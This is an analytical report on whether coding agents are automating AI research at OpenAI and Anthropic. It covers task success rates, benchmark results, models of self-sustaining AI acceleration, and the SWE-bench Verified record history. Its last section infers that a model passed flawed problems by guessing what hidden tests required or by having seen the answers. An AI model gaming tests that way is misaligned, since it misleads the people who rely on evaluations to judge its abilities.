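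A lab that kept a long lead in coding with no more chips than its rivals would provide a clearer test. If that lab also overtook them in video and drug design, the claim that coding is an ordinary market would be hard to defend.

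## How far coding skill carries over to AI research

The argument that coding decides the competition among labs starts from the claim that agents good at programming can also do AI research. By late 2026, agents could do much of the work when someone else had set the goal and a computer could check the result. They were far less reliable at building complicated systems unaided and at deciding what was worth studying. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic measuring their own products, but outside researchers have run a few tests.

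### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's researchers give tasks to its coding agents, and the company estimates how often the agents complete them without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated a success rate of 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

An AI system judges whether the agents succeeded. When OpenAI described this method in September, alongside an earlier set of figures, it said it sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Leaving those out probably favors tasks with a clear result, such as a program that either runs or doesn't, over tasks where researchers might disagree about the quality of the answer. In the September figures, OpenAI also counted tasks as successful when a person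 had stepped in, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI updated its method before November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend.

Some of the rise since March may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the success rate is 35%. If they delegate four easy tasks for every hard one, it rises to 50% with the same agents. But researchers who trust better agents with harder work will see more failures. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the figures could understate the improvement in agents as easily as overstate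 it.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch. A 23% success rate then saves an average of 11 minutes per task, and a 46% rate saves 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate saves almost five times as much time because checking takes just as long at either rate. The researcher can't skip the check, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

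Success also varies widely with the type of work. The table gives OpenAI's estimates for August to October 2026, drawn from its own report, TechRadar, and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The table mixes single tasks with broader categories.

| Work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
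| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of the lowest rates are for writing software, such as inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, and environments, in which a model practices tasks or takes tests. Both have to work as part of a larger system, where a small mistake may stay hidden for a long time, whereas monitoring a run is mostly reading measurements and noticing trouble. The tasks probably also differ in length, which could explain some of the gap. Even so, the agents' weaknesses include some kinds of programming.

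A lab can therefore still gain a lot over its rivals from a better coding agent. If one lab's agents could write serving code unaided 75% of the time and a competitor's only 25%, the competitor's staff would have to do a lot of work that the first lab's staff could skip.

We can also use these rates to roughly estimate how often an agent could run a whole experiment alone. Suppose an experiment involves building an environment, launching a training run, monitoring it and analyzing the results. If the average rates applied to each step and the steps were independent, an agent would complete all four unaided only about 5% of the time (0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58). On average, a person would have to step in at two of the four steps.

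In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the companies' data to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark of software tasks come to almost nine hours, 33 times his OpenAI figure.

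Part of that gap comes from how METR measures time. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. Naam's other explanation is that benchmarks have to use tasks a computer can mark, and real research is messier. If he is right, a lab with a long lead on coding benchmarks could have a much smaller lead in research.

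### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic has run more tightly controlled experiments. Whenever it releases a model, Anthropic gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

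This kind of research is very close to coding, because Claude is told what to improve and quickly learns whether each change helped. The result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from those much larger programs. Still, the contrast with OpenAI's 25% for inference and serving code is striking, since speed matters a great deal there too. One likely reason for the gap is that Anthropic's exercise comes with correctness checks, while an agent working on a real system may have to find out for itself what could go wrong.

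Anthropic left more of the work to the agents in an April 2026 AI safety project. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another.

The agents were scored on how much of the accuracy gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model they closed. Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% right when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 70% right when trained only on the weak supervisor's answers, the method has closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

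This is the best evidence so far that agents can do more than carry out other people's experiments. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents also spent about 800 hours on the problem, compared with about 80 for two people working 40-hour weeks. A lab benefits from that extra effort either way, but the agents may have won partly by trying many more things. Testing enough variations against one score can also produce a method that works only under the conditions of the test, which would fit the poor transfer to larger models.

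### How much of Anthropic's research Claude "leads"

A few successful projects don't show how much of a lab's ordinary research its agents can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking that share directly with an R&D Automation Index. The paper estimates that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

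On Epoch AI's automation scale, "leads" is level 4 out of 5, where a person still supervises the work, and level 5 is full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

The word "leads" may suggest more than its definition supports. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. This work is valuable but doesn't require Claude to decide what Anthropic should study, and an agent could lead a large share of the hours in a research program without choosing its direction.

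The measurement is also uncertain. Anthropic builds the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, weights tasks by human working time, and relies partly on ratings by Claude. An increase from less than 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for the ratings alone to explain. But a task can move from level 3 to level 4 because a person writes a shorter request and checks less often, even if the finished work is no better.

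OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't show which lab has the better research agents. OpenAI measures success on tasks that its researchers choose to delegate, while Anthropic estimates the share of all its research work that agents do. If researchers delegate 40% of their work and agents complete half of that unaided, the agents have done 20% of the total. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks rose from 26% to 76% in six months. The 76% rate is much higher than OpenAI's rates, but Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and the two labs use different AI systems to judge success.

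METR, which examined Anthropic's research from inside the company, offers a more independent view. In a statement that ETV Bharat printed, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized one of METR's conclusions: AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. METR's judgment deserves some weight, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for it.

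### Tests by outside researchers

Public benchmarks show a difference between repeating research and improving on it. One of them, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and achieved near-perfect scores fifteen months later. The agent has to get someone else's software working and run it correctly, which coding agents do every day.

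Agents do much worse when they have to find a better way to train a model. Vaughan's *AI4AI-Bench* describes a benchmark of the same name, which Chi, Li, Hong and colleagues published in August 2026. The benchmark has ten programs, each of which trains a model with a different method. An agent receives one of these programs and a test that takes little compute, which it can use to try out ideas. It has four hours on one powerful chip to study the program and submit changes to the code. The benchmark then trains a model from scratch for up to twelve hours and scores it with a measure that the agent hasn't seen.

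A score of 0.1 means the agent did no better than the unchanged program, and 1.0 is the best possible result. The average across 290 attempts by six models was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 0.250, a sixth of the way from the unchanged program to the best possible result. In 43% of attempts, the agent scored lower than the unchanged program would have.

The agents' scores depended heavily on what they chose to change. Submissions that changed only how the training run operates, such as how long it lasts or how often it saves its progress, averaged 0.126. Submissions that changed how the model learns, for example by rewriting the formula that measures its errors, averaged 0.226. The starting score was 0.1, so the average gain from changing how the model learns was about five times as large.

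Models were more likely to try changing the learning method when they reasoned longer. They did so in 8% of submissions at the lowest effort setting and 64% at the highest. Vaughan concludes that extra effort mainly makes an agent more likely to attempt a scientific change, since the changes themselves improved much less. So some of the agents' apparent weakness at research comes from a tendency to stick to familiar programming fixes. But even at the highest setting, the average score was only 0.196.

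A few attempts went much better. In one, an agent worked on a program that shrinks a trained language model by removing parts of it. The agent replaced the program's one-step method with a three-stage procedure, which cut the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 53.4 to 13. In the three best attempts, the agent first built a way to measure what was happening, such as a faster test, and only then changed the method. Good researchers also work this way, and the agents evidently can too, though not reliably.

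AI4AI-Bench may underestimate what a lab's agents can do. It gives agents four hours to improve a training method, and a human expert might not get far in that time either. Anthropic's agents had 800 hours for a single problem. The results also don't include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. But a lab can't give every idea 800 hours of work and a purpose-built score, so how well agents choose ideas at the start still matters.

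### Choosing what to study

Many OpenAI researchers would choose an AI model over human help with engineering. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. OpenAI's Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. But the researchers think people are still better at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

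The researchers are less sure that people will keep their advantage in ideas. One in pre-training had "no confidence" that it would last long. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts depend on memory, and people may tend to take credit for an idea that grew out of a conversation with an agent.

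Anthropic has tried to measure judgment directly. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It then showed several models the session up to that moment and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

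Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researchers' choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The comparison covered only 129 moments, so chance could move each figure by about eight percentage points in either direction. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Neither figure shows that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so a model could often win by suggesting something sensible. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researchers made good choices that Claude might have missed. A Claude judge may also prefer suggestions that resemble its own. The test is more useful for comparing Claude models with each other, which is how Anthropic says it should be read.

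It also covers only small decisions. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is much closer to programming than choosing what a team should study for the next six months. Anthropic argues that day-to-day research is largely a chain of these small decisions, so getting better at them should help a model run a whole investigation. That may be true once the investigation has a clear purpose, but a researcher can make every small decision well and still spend months on a question that wasn't worth asking.

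Anthropic suggests that models might eventually acquire "research taste", just as they eventually learned to explain why a joke is funny. It also admits that more computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. The main difficulty is that feedback is far slower than in coding. A lab may need months to learn whether a research direction was good, and it never learns what the directions it rejected would have produced. Models therefore have far fewer examples from which to learn this judgment.

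AI research is closest to coding when someone has already decided what counts as success. This covers speeding up a program, reproducing a result, monitoring a training run and, increasingly, designing experiments to raise a given score. Building large systems is also coding, but agents aren't yet reliable at it, so a lab could gain a good deal by making them more reliable. Work that depends on choosing problems includes deciding what to study, defining the score, and judging whether a result from a small model is worth testing in an expensive training run.

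Labs can make some research questions suitable for agents by defining a result that a computer can measure. Before Anthropic's agents could work on supervision, people had to turn a vague safety question into a measurable gap. A lab that is good at this may get more research out of its agents than a rival whose agents program slightly better.

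## Whether automated research speeds up AI progress

A coding agent can save a researcher many hours without making the next model arrive much sooner. If coding takes half of the time on a project and agents make it 10 times faster, research becomes only about 1.8 times faster. By Amdahl's law, the speedup could not exceed 2 even if coding took no time at all. The lab would gain more by extending its agents to other work than by speeding up coding further. If agents also did half of the remaining work 10 times faster, research would become about 3.1 times faster.

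This calculation assumes that researchers do the same work as before, only faster, but in practice labs do more of the tasks that become easier. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were worth less to it than that time. Anthropic also says that its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than it can pursue. OpenAI expects its overall progress to lag behind the growth in its code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

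The calculation also leaves out the feedback from better models to faster research. How much the feedback adds depends on its strength.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, and most of his coauthors are academic economists.

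Their model is a loop with three links. Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, better efficiency produces more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. They describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

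The three numbers are multiplied because their product gives the size of each efficiency gain relative to the one before it. If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain leads to another of 0.5%, then one of 0.25%, and the gains soon become negligible. If the product is 1.2, a 1% gain leads to another of 1.2%, then one of 1.44%, and the gains keep growing.

The returns to research are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Good ideas get harder to find, so a field usually needs more and more effort to keep improving at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1.

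Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Models gain about 6.5 points when their training computation rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*). They assume that the same proportional increase in efficiency has the same effect, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.

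They have almost no direct evidence for the third value, the response of research effort to capability, but they can calculate how large it would have to be. With the other two values at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research 15% more productive.

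Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. At that time, studies didn't conclusively show that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a rise of about 9.4 times (1.15^16 ≈ 9.4).

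Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because staff probably overestimated their own uplift and because research depends on computing power, which doesn't quadruple when researchers work four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If labor counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

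The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold, partly because some cover only pre-training and others the whole process. The table shows what each estimate would imply if research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
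| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration and 3% would not. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher. Research effort probably also responds more strongly to capability now, since each new model helps researchers much more than early GPT models did. The calculation is therefore a reasonable argument that the acceleration wasn't self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is a poor guide to 2027.

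Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal to a lab. At 9% per point, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, so a 1% efficiency gain from new staff or chips grows to 1 + 0.56 + 0.32 + …, or about 2.3%. At 3% per point, it grows to about 1.2%. As long as a lab keeps adding people and chips, feedback of this strength could eventually make its algorithmic efficiency grow 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

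*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar threshold using a different method. It uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the ratio is 1.2, each improvement in AI eventually leads to a larger one. But the larger improvement comes only after a lab has built the next model, so gains can't compound by more than about 20% per development cycle, however many agents the lab runs.

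Burtsev's model also shows why fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving it. A lab that doubles its staff and chips will improve faster even if the feedback is weak. Conversely, feedback can pass the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up.

He adds that several labs together can pass the threshold when none would alone. If two labs each have a feedback strength of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from improvements they learn from each other, the combined strength is 1.1, so progress speeds up at both. Neither lab would pull ahead, because the acceleration depends on their sharing advances.

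### Narrow and broad capabilities

The argument that coding is the decisive skill also holds only if faster research improves models at other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI system needs only the narrow ones to speed up its own development, so it could keep getting better at optimizing training code while its ability to run a marketing campaign or make a film improved slowly.

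Whether the broad capabilities keep up depends on how much each efficiency gain improves them. Suppose one doubling of efficiency raises a model's scores in both coding and video by 4 points. If the next doubling adds 4 points in coding but only 2 in video, and the one after that adds 4 and 1, progress in video can slow even if the doublings come faster. This could happen if there were too little good video data to train the model on.

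Both views of coding could then be partly right. The lab with the best agents would pull ahead in AI research, mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers. A rival could still keep its lead in a market where quality is hard to check or data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they point out that it could broaden. For example, a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

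Progress may be uneven within AI research too. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, agents can at most double the program's speed. Or suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $5 million each. If agents make one of them 10 times cheaper, the total falls from $10 million to $5.5 million, and further work on that process can save only another $500,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows until agents learn to improve the next part. A coding leader might therefore get a burst of progress rather than a lead that grows indefinitely.

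### How much faster researchers work

Estimates of uplift range from below zero to twelvefold. The last row of the table is a calculation from OpenAI's survey, explained below.

| Evidence | Effect on productivity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial with software developers, 2025 | Negative | Cunningham and colleagues |
| METR's survey of technical workers, May 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times | Cunningham and colleagues |
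| Poll of Anthropic researchers, March 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times as much as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | About 12 times | The Indian Express |
| Survey of OpenAI research staff, 2026 | About 1.7 times | OpenAI |

METR's trial studied experienced open-source developers and the AI tools of early 2025. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence of how they affect work now. Most later figures are people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, and METR has found that developers can overestimate this.

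In its poll, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should keep people from counting work like the 800 fixes. But Anthropic thinks many respondents may not have considered the question carefully, and it expects the true uplift was somewhat less than fourfold.

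The eightfold rise in merged code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but it measures only quantity. Agents may write longer code than people would, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

The twelvefold estimate is even less reliable. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's uplift isn't the same as the whole company's.

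However, the twelvefold figure in the polls was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that research effort would cross the threshold if it doubled every 4.5 ECI points, a gain that takes three to four months at the frontier's recent pace. If the polls were accurate and measured all of Anthropic's research effort, the feedback would be close to sustaining itself. Neither condition is likely to hold, but the rise is a reason not to assume that the 9% from earlier models still applies.

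*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the uplift is 100/60, or about 1.7. The question is hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed they could still use older agents. But they had to weigh agents against something they value, and the result is close to that of METR's survey and far below Anthropic's estimates.

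### How fast the models are improving

A more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025, but the difference may come from measurement, because OpenAI uses its own version of the index, on which its models score higher than on Epoch AI's. Meanwhile, the work done by OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold, from half a workday to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, but progress has not sped up by anything close to that much.

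Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how fast the index would rise without any acceleration. A yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points a year to the index. Training computation has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which adds another 9 to 10. The total is 16 or 17 points, slightly more than Epoch AI has measured. If AI had doubled the pace of algorithmic progress across the field, the index should have risen by 23 to 25 points a year. However, this test can't rule out that AI is making up for something else, such as slower growth in computing power or ideas getting harder to find.

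METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, found a much larger change. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

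METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the change. If computing power used to provide half of Anthropic's progress and kept growing as before, progress from everything else must have become about 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. That is about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This may explain why Anthropic reported in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace, since Anthropic counted only the speedup caused by AI, while METR's 1.9 includes all causes. In his statement in ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

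Several things could explain why Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled while the public index has risen steadily. METR had scores for models that Anthropic hasn't released. An estimate that left out the newest of these, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 rather than 1.9. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. The public index follows whichever lab has the best model, and the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. One lab can therefore speed up a lot without the frontier doing so.

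Another limitation of the index METR used is that it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast at coding and mathematics without improving twice as fast at everything else. METR thought the index might exaggerate the real improvement for this reason.

Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes that even METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. Naam relies on OpenAI's records of everyday research, which show that from June to October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict.

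The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a lab can use fast progress on well-specified tasks to speed up its work before agents can handle messier research. METR's result is the best evidence that automated research speeds up AI progress, because METR saw internal data and compared Anthropic with its own past. But the result covers only one lab, and the report is heavily redacted. It supports a speedup from AI of somewhat less than twofold, with a real chance that the true figure is much smaller.

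### Whether computing power will hold research back

The speedup could fade if agents produce ideas faster than a lab can test them. Testing takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Running the agents also requires chips. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, or roughly $600,000 over a working year.

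Erdil and Barnett's argument that a chip shortage would limit automated research relied on a figure from manufacturing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried in 2025 to measure how well researchers and chips can replace each other in AI research itself. They used changes in the relative prices of the two, because labs that can easily replace chips with researchers should shift toward researchers when chips become relatively expensive. Their results were inconclusive.

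Nobody outside the labs knows how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If researchers can test an idea on a small model of fixed size, a lab with 10 times as many chips can run 10 times as many tests. But if a test has to be 1% of the size of the final training run, and the lab uses its extra chips to make that run 10 times larger, each test also needs 10 times as much computing power. The lab can then run no more tests than before, and agents that come up with many more ideas would have to wait for chips to test them.

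Research by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) points toward the second possibility. They estimate that algorithmic improvements in pre-training raised efficiency by 2.5 times a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. Over five years, that is a 98-fold gain for the large models and less than eightfold for the small ones. Many improvements therefore produce their full gain only when a lab also trains larger models, and an AI researcher that discovered them on a fixed number of chips would gain less from them. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have found different methods.

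Tom Davidson of Forethought and his co-authors have modeled a way around the shortage. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and those chips lead to more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single company and say this loop is clearly happening already. They expect the effect across the economy to be slower than feedback through algorithms, since new chips need power and buildings. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects.

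Efficiency gains also let a lab run more experiments on its existing chips. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments with models of that level. This helps most when researchers can keep learning from models of that level, and less if they have to test every new idea on a model close to the frontier.

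Evidence from inside the labs is mixed. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a lack of chips, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation and it wasn't confident in the result. OpenAI says that computing power already limits its progress and may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. It cut the chips for its Astra-class training experiments by 59% in one week of August 2026 because of new security rules. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, which suggests that its researchers had plenty of other experiments to run.

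OpenAI's staff seem to value chips highly too. On a separate question in the same survey, the median answer was to trade 30% of their team's computing power to keep their agents, a smaller share than they would give up of their team's headcount. If chips are this scarce, a lab with more computing power will get a larger speedup than a rival with equally good coding agents, because it can test more of what its agents propose.

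## Who has led the coding benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

If a lead in coding compounds, the leading lab should hold the coding records for longer each time and by wider margins. Some months later, it should also move ahead in general capability. Published scores allow a rough check of both predictions. From late 2024 to mid-2026, Anthropic held the best-known coding record more than any other lab, but rivals took it several times, and OpenAI led the ECI for most of that period.

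### What SWE-bench Verified asks a model to do

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a user's description of a problem and the project's code from before it was fixed, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Its changes must pass all of the hidden tests, which check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version and removed those that seemed unfair (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

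The table lists the record scores that labs announced for their own released models, based on one attempt at each problem. The last column shows the number of days until another lab announced a better score.

| Lab and model | Release | Score | Points above the previous record | Days until another lab led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 22, 2024 | 49.0% | – | 90 |
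| DeepSeek, R1 | January 20, 2025 | 49.2% | 0.2 | 11 |
| OpenAI, o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | 49.3% | 0.1 | 24 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 62.3% | 13.0 | 29 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 63.8% | 1.5 | 22 |
| OpenAI, o3 | April 16, 2025 | 69.1% | 5.3 | 36 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | 72.7% | 3.6 | 77 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 74.9% | 0.4 | 53 |
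| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | 77.2% | 2.3 | 51 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | 77.9% | 0.7 | 5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 80.9% | 3.0 | Not overtaken |

Anthropic also raised its own record to 74.5% in August 2025, two days before GPT-5 came out with a score of 74.9%. CodingFleet, a blog that reviews coding models, claims that Claude held the record at every milestone, but it doesn't list a Claude score of 74.9%.

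The record passed from one lab to another ten times between January and November 2025. Anthropic's first four leads lasted 90, 29, 77 and 51 days, with no sign of getting longer.

Anthropic's fifth lead looks different from its earlier ones. Rivals nearly caught up at first. GPT-5.2 reached 80.0% in December 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 80.6% in February 2026, according to Steel.dev, which tracks who reported each score. Anthropic then announced 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. It may be pulling away, but OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the test in February, and R&D World has no figure for GPT-5.5.

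The length and size of the earlier leads depend on which scores are counted. OpenAI announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, four months before it released the model. Counting that score would give OpenAI a lead of 153 days. OpenAI also reported 61% for o3-mini with internal tools, and counting that score would cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's margin from 13.0 points to 1.3. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3% when it could make several attempts and submit the best one. The released versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both scored lower than that with one attempt.

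### What OpenAI's audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In one problem, the model must make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

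There are about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, failing only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required, or its training data may have included the answers.

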